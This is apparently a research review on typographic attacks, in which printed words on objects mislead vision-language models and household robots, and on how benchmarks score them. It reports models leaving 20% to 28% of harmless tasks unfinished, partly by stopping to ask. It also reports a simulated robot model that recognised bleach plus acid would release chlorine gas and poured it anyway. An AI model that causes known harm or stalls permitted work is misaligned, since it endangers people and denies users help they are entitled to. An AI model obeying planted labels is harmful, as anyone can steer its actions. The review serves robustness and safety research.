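A hospital study from Ghana, *Caustic soda ingestion in children under-5 years presenting for fluoroscopic examinations*, includes a case similar to the robot's. A father told his ten-year-old to give a younger child some prescribed medicine. Somebody had stored caustic soda in a medicine bottle beside the real medicines, and the ten-year-old, who couldn't tell them apart, gave the child the caustic soda as well. The instruction was harmless, but the bottle and its location both suggested that the caustic soda was medicine.

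Consider a robot that has to bring a glass of water and finds an open bottle labelled "water". Let q be the probability that it holds cleaning fluid, H the harm of serving cleaning fluid, and c the nuisance of a needless question. If asking would reliably prevent the harm, the robot should ask whenever

$$qH > c, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad q > \frac{c}{H}$$

If one such bottle in 1,000 holds cleaning fluid, and serving it is 100,000 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, then the expected harm of serving is 100 times the harm of asking, so the robot should ask before serving. (These numbers are also invented.) "Water" is still the best answer to "What is in this bottle?", with a probability of 99.9%, so an image classifier would be right to output it. For a sealed bottle from a shop, the probability of cleaning fluid might be far below one in 100,000, and the robot could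 serve it without asking.

The risks are reversed if the label says "bleach" and the liquid looks like water. Treating water as bleach only wastes a little water, so the robot should believe a warning on weaker evidence than it needs for a reassuring label. It should also leave the warning in place. One of Alt's tasks is to remove a tatty label from a canister of 30% sodium hydroxide (caustic soda) solution. The models chose the unsafe action in 6 of 60 episodes when they only had to say what an imagined robot should do, and in 34 of 60 when they controlled the simulated arm.

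### Looking again, asking and reporting a conflict

A second look helps when the missing information is visible from somewhere else. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, point out that a robot can find out what is there by looking, but only the user can tell it what they want. They tested four methods in nine real scenes with books and medicine boxes. A robot that could move its camera and ask questions found the right object in all nine. Two methods that could ask but not move the camera succeeded in seven and failed when the requested box was out of view. Each method had only one trial per scene, so the results are closer to a demonstration than a measurement. Looking was not always more efficient than asking, since the robot needed 16 extra views to find a volume number on a book when a single question would have been enough.

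*Not What You Asked For* recommends confirming an object from several angles before marking it on the map, and running the classifier again just before the robot grasps it. Either step might have prevented the three mistakes with the knife. They seem less likely to help with the 37 stickers, because the same CLIP model would be processing the same word. The paper also proposes treating any match that involves printed text as untrusted until a second check confirms it. This is more promising if the second check relies on something other than CLIP, but the robot would have to check every labelled jar in the kitchen twice.

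A robot can't identify a clear liquid in a water bottle from any camera angle, so it has to ask or leave the bottle alone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents a planner that measures its uncertainty and requests help when it is too uncertain to continue. This planner wouldn't necessarily detect a misleading sticker, because CLIP matched the word as strongly as it matched the real object. To notice the problem, the robot would have to judge the object's appearance and the writing separately and compare the results.

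Current models may not do this well. For *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the signs in street photographs and had 20 chat-style models guess where each picture was taken. All 20 did worse with the signs erased, and worse still with signs naming places on another continent. The median error grew from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km with the false ones. They also tested whether two older models could notice the conflict between the signs and the rest of the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified it in 14.2% of the altered pictures and GPT-4o mini in 32.8%. A prompt meant to make them more alert raised Gemini's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19.3%. Some of these misses are reasonable, since many restaurants are named after distant cities.

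A robot that notices a conflict has to report it before acting. In 73% of the unsafe episodes in Alt's tests, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. One model recognised that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and poured the bleach anyway. The robot's report should name both sides of the conflict, as in "The label says water, but the liquid is blue. Should I still bring it?" The reply should address that conflict. Alt found that models that had first refused often gave in after a general reassurance from the operator, and argues that an override should explicitly acknowledge the specific hazard.

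A robot can also ask too often. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, committed few unsafe acts in Alt's tests. But when they controlled a robot, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, partly because they stopped to ask and partly because some movements failed.

A label can mislead a robot even when it matches what the robot sees. The Associated Press reported in *Police: Chemicals in tea due to earlier mix-up* (2014) that a restaurant worker in Utah had sweetened iced tea from a bag of sugar that someone had accidentally mixed with an industrial cleaning product a month earlier. The tea severely burned a customer's mouth and oesophagus. The bag was a sugar bag and its contents passed for sugar, so a robot that carefully compared the two would have made the same mistake.

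A quick test of a different kind can help in such cases. In June 2022, a summer programme in Juneau, Alaska, served floor sealant instead of milk to 12 children and two adults. The sealant was milky white, and its pouches had been stored next to pouches of milk. According to Juneau Empire's *‘Sip before serve’ policy violated in milk mishap*, the food company required its staff to taste drinks before serving them, and one of its vice presidents said a sip would have revealed the mistake.

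## When following a label counts as a robustness failure

A model is robust if its answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that shouldn't affect them. To call "iPod" a robustness failure is therefore to claim both that the answer is wrong and that a change that should have made no difference caused it. A robot that sweetened tea from the contaminated sugar bag would have made a mistake, but few researchers would call it a robustness failure, because nothing visible pointed to the right answer.

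### Changes that leave the right answer alone

Most work on robustness concerns adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The labelled apple fits this definition only if "iPod" is a mistake, so the definition can't settle whether it is one.

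In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define mistakes using an oracle O that gives each image its true label or marks it as impossible to label. In practice, a group of people serves as the oracle. The model's answer f(x\*) to an altered image x\* is a mistake when f(x\*) ≠ O(x\*).

Asking people about every altered image is slow, so most researchers use a substitute. They take an image x that the model gets right, alter it slightly, and count a failure if the answer changes:

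$$f(x)=O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^*)\ne f(x)$$

The middle condition limits the size of the change. It is meant to justify an assumption the formula leaves out, that O(x\*) = O(x). If nobody can see a difference between the two images, the original's label is also right for the altered copy.

A paper note is a large, obvious change, so its size can't justify that assumption. Someone has to argue that the right answer is still the same, and whether it is depends on the question. For the labelled apple,

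$$O_{\text{object}}(x^*) = O_{\text{object}}(x), \qquad O_{\text{caption}}(x^*) \ne O_{\text{caption}}(x)$$

An apple with a note on it is still an apple, but a good caption would mention the note. Both sides of the argument about CLIP could accept this. They disagree about whether a zero-shot classifier is supposed to name the object or choose the best caption for the image.

In some systems, people add text to an image to change the right answer. Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022), in *CLIPPO*, describe a Google model that has no text encoder and processes captions as pictures of writing. To ask it about a photograph, they printed the question along the top. If the question is "What color is the dog?", the right answer is a colour. A model that had learned to ignore printed words could not use the question, so robustness to added text would be a defect in this model, at least for text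 in that position.

### Attackers with realistic aims

Gilmer and colleagues complain that much research on defences assumes that attackers can make only tiny changes. They couldn't find a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. One example of what they call a content-preserving change is when someone who illegally streams a boxing match crops the picture or adds a border to get past a copyright filter, while making sure viewers can still follow the fight. A typographic attack is also content-preserving, since the note on an apple can be as obvious as the attacker likes, as long as the apple is still clearly an apple.

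They also ask whether the attacker has an easier way to do the same damage. Subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car takes skill, but anyone can knock the sign over. Similarly, a person who can leave a misleading sticker in a kitchen to fool the household robot could hide the cups instead. The threat is more realistic for website filters, where an uploader controls little besides the picture. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) notes that researchers have used CLIP in systems that detect hateful content and fake news.

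The same kind of mistake can happen without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that slowed down because of a speed limit on a shirt would be making a mistake whether or not the pedestrian meant to fool it. An attacker's intention matters for security, but it has little bearing on whether the model's answer was right.

### Pictures that everyone labels the same way

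If attackers can submit any picture they like, there may be no labelled original to compare it with, so people have to judge each picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models classified such pictures as birds or bicycles. A picture counted only if at least three human judges labelled it and they all agreed. A model could abstain, as long as it correctly classified at least 80% of a separate set of ordinary pictures. It lost if it confidently gave even one picture the opposite of the judges' label.

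Suppose an attacker submits a photograph of a bird with a note saying "bicycle". The judges decide whether the photograph contains a bicycle or a depiction of one, such as a drawing or a toy. The picture counts only if they all choose "definitely no", which means each is confident that no other judge will guess "yes". The instructions don't mention written words. Most judges presumably wouldn't treat a word as a depiction, but a single hesitant judge would be enough to exclude the picture. The rules also exclude pictures in which something covers part of the object, so a note stuck to the bird, like the one on the apple, would be rejected, but a note beside it, as in SCAM, could be accepted.

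When all the judges agree, a model's wrong answer is hard to excuse, because an unclear question would probably have divided the judges too. But the strictness of this standard depends on how many people take part. If each judge independently has a 95% chance of answering "bird", the chance that n judges all do so is

$$0.95^n$$

which is 86% for three judges, 60% for ten and 13% for forty. The standard is also better for proving that failures exist than for measuring how common they are, since it discards every picture that people find difficult. Those include many of the pictures where reading a label would help.

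Letting a model abstain is a good idea for labelled objects. In SCAM, a model must choose between "clock" and "taxi" even if it has detected that the note conflicts with the object. In Brown and colleagues' contest, the model could abstain on such a picture without penalty, much as a robot could ask before fetching something.

### Ignoring a label that is true

A model can also fail by not changing its answer. Tramèr and colleagues study altered images for which

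$$f(x^*)=f(x) \quad\text{but}\quad O(x^*)\ne O(x)$$

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a model trained to disregard small changes still answers "3".

The researchers showed altered digits to 40 people to find out when the right answer had changed. They counted the answer as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled a digit agreed on a new one. They then tested a model whose developers had proved it would keep at least 87% accuracy under any change within a set limit. On 100 digits altered within that limit, the model gave the original answer 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched the people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the original labels still applying.

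Other models had the same problem. On one set of digits that people agreed had changed, an ordinary model matched the new labels 80% of the time, while models built to resist small changes matched them 27% to 58% of the time.

The two white cartons on the pharmacy shelf are a similar pair. Photographs of them might differ only in the few pixels that spell the drug's name, but the right answers differ. A version of CLIP with part of its ability to read text disabled, as in *Dyslexify*, could easily give the same answer to both. That is also a failure by Tramèr and colleagues' definition. But ignoring text would improve the model's score on a benchmark where every added word is false, so a fair benchmark also needs pairs of pictures in which a change of wording changes the right answer.

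Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always separated harmless changes to an image from important ones would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any image by finding the nearest labelled example. The proof isn't about writing in particular, but it suggests that we are unlikely to find a simple rule for which words matter.

The oracle sees only the image, and a sealed carton with a false label can look exactly like one with a true label. No rule that uses only the image can name the contents of both correctly. In a robustness test, the right answer for a sealed carton therefore has to be the one the image best supports, as "Smarties" was for the closed tube. A model that names the wrong drug because somebody swapped the labels is wrong about the contents but hasn't failed the test.

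### How papers count a successful attack

Papers on typographic attacks report success in several ways, and the choice can change the result a good deal. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 photographs right, and that somebody then adds a misleading word to each. Of those 80, the model still gets 50 right, gives the attack word for 20 and gives another wrong answer for 10. Of the 20 it had got wrong, it now gets 3 right, gives the attack word for 10 and repeats its old answer for 7. The same (invented) results produce five different figures:

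| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 80 − 53 | 27 points |
| Attack word, among pictures first answered correctly | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Any wrong answer, among pictures first answered correctly | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Attack word, among all pictures | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Any change of answer | 43 / 100 | 43% |

For images a model first classified correctly, Wang and colleagues report both how often lettering leads to any wrong answer and how often it leads to the attack word. They concentrate on the first figure because, they reason, any misclassification can be harmful, as when a system mistakes one road sign for another. That suits a study of damage, but the attack word is better evidence that a model followed a label, since lettering can also cause a mistake by covering part of the object. Counting only the attack word can miss some effects of reading, though,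 such as "pizza" making CLIP favour other foods. SCAM's two-option test can't separate the two kinds of error, because the only wrong answer is the attack word.

Wang and colleagues tested only the 30,940 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures (about 62%) that their model had classified correctly. Researchers who study adversarial examples commonly do this to ensure that they count only mistakes the attack caused. *Not What You Asked For* similarly kept only 59 of its 1,199 robot episodes.

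The practice also removes every picture on which text could correct a mistake. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* tested such pictures, adding text that supported the right answer to 100 pictures that each model had misclassified as real or AI-generated. The text corrected up to 74.0% of one model's mistakes and up to 61.0% of another's. Random text corrected 38% and 15%, so part of the gain came from adding any text at all. With only two possible answers, any change to a wrong answer corrects it. The rest of the gain came from what the text said. These models seem to follow added text whether it is true or false.

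Wang and colleagues also found that attacks worked less often on pictures for which the model had given the right class a high probability. Text may therefore have more influence on the pictures they left out. Some of that influence would be reasonable, because a label deserves more weight when the object is hard to recognise.

In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) used the measure in the bottom row of the table, which they call the label switching rate. They printed 150 different words on 274 pictures. CLIP changed its answer on 74% to 93% of the pictures when the candidate names included the printed word, and on 28% to 41% when they didn't. This measure needs no answer key, so it works even when people disagree about the right answer. But it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one, so it measures the printed word's influence rather than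 the model's failures.

### What people call an object with a word on it

None of SCAM, RIO-Bench, and Wang and colleagues' test reports answers from people who saw the altered pictures without knowing the purpose. The nearest evidence comes from psychology. In *Distinct Patterns of Brain Activity Characterise Lexical Activation and Competition* (2014), Piai, Roelofs and colleagues had 17 Dutch adults name 36 line drawings with words printed on them. The participants had learned the pictures' names beforehand and were told to ignore the words.

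People are good at ignoring a word on a picture when told to. In *Effects of transcranial magnetic stimulation over the left posterior superior temporal gyrus*, which used this kind of task, they made mistakes on about 3% to 4% of pictures with an unrelated word, 5% to 5.5% with a related word, and under 1% when the word matched the picture. In one list of pictures, an unrelated word slowed their responses from 724 to 844 milliseconds. So a clear instruction prevents most wrong answers, but the word still has some influence.

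People also disagree about names for reasons unrelated to the printed word. In *Neural evidence for phonologically based language production deficits in older adults*, participants gave the expected name 70.5% of the time, and the kind of distracting word made no significant difference. Earlier participants had agreed on the names of the same pictures about 72% of the time. Roughly another 10% of answers were acceptable alternatives. Researchers studying labelled objects would therefore have to accept synonyms, or they would mistake ordinary variation in naming for confusion about the label.

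These experiments show that people can name the object when told to. To test the ambiguity argument, researchers would have to show the labelled apple to people who had never heard of typographic attacks, and ask some of them "What is this?" and others for a caption. If nearly everyone in the first group answered "an apple", it would be hard to argue that the question was unclear.

### The case for calling it a failure

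Typographic attacks are very easy to carry out. Cheng and colleagues needed no information about the model to choose their misleading words. LLaVA-v1.5 recognised 97.6% of the objects when the printed word was only 20% opaque, but 39.6% when it was fully opaque. A person could read the word and still see the object, so the added text destroyed very little information.

Following the label is also often unwanted. Someone sorting fruit or filtering uploads doesn't benefit from a classifier whose output anyone can change with a pen, and this weakness makes the product less safe even if the task is underspecified.

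Most importantly, models can still follow the label when the question is clear. Even with the prompt that helped it most, which told it not to be affected by printed text, LLaVA-v1.5 lost about 14 points. In such cases, an irrelevant word leads the model to answer something other than what the user asked.

A model can also follow a label without treating the word as evidence. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, CLIP treated the made-up word "zarp" as if it named a colour, whatever the colour of the ink. A meaningless word can't be evidence about ink, so CLIP was more likely matching the printed letters to a candidate answer.

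### The case for calling the task underspecified

The usual definition of a robustness failure requires a right answer that stays the same, but zero-shot classification has no single right answer until somebody chooses a question. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, CLIP matched at least 97.8% of the coloured words correctly when every candidate had the form "The text says X". A test that expected the ink colour would count many of the same matches as mistakes.

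Before running a Stroop test on CLIP, *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested several wordings of the question to find out whether CLIP responded to it properly. CLIP still chose the written colour for 81.1% of the pictures and the ink colour for only about 17%. This is better evidence than a test with one arbitrary wording. But CLIP's training did little to teach it what such wordings mean, so it may still have had no usable instruction about which colour to choose.

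What people call this behavior also affects how they try to fix it. People who call it a failure may try to make the model less sensitive to writing, which can leave it unable to distinguish two cartons. They may instead state the question and build a model that can use the question if they see the task as underspecified. Results for newer models support that approach: GPT-4o lost less than 3 points on SCAM and could still read.

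The argument is much weaker for chat-style models, because they receive a question. Even for CLIP, it doesn't make a wrong name correct.

### A short test

Four questions separate most of these cases:

1. Was the question clear? A person given exactly what the model received should be able to tell whether to name the object, read the writing or use both.
2. Do people agree on the answer? They should see the altered picture without knowing the purpose of the test. Researchers should set the required level of agreement in advance and accept synonyms.
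3. Was the label relevant evidence, and was it strong enough to outweigh the object's appearance? If it was, following it was reasonable even if it turned out to be false.
4. Did the word change the model's answer anyway? The model should get the picture right with a blank note or an irrelevant word, and wrong with the misleading one.

Following a label is a robustness failure if the question is clear, people agree on the answer, and the label makes the model answer wrongly even though it is too weak as evidence to change the answer people agree on. Ignoring a label is also a robustness failure if the question is clear and the model's answer stays the same when a relevant change in the label's wording changes the answer people agree on.

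Assuming people agree on "clock", a chat-style model's answer of "taxi" counts as a failure when the model was asked what is depicted beside the note. CLIP's answer of "iPod" is less certain to be a failure, because a list of names and a template may not have made the question clear. If a fruit sorter built around CLIP gives that answer, the sorter as a whole has failed even if CLIP alone hasn't, because the builder has decided what the question is.

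A false label can mislead everyone, so agreement among people isn't enough to decide whether following it is a failure. Most people can't tell apart the similar aircraft in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, so they might all accept the printed name, which the benchmark would mark wrong. Following the name is a reasonable mistake for a model that can't tell the aircraft apart. If a model named the aircraft correctly and confidently before the text was added, changing its answer is much harder to defend, because it had good evidence against the label.
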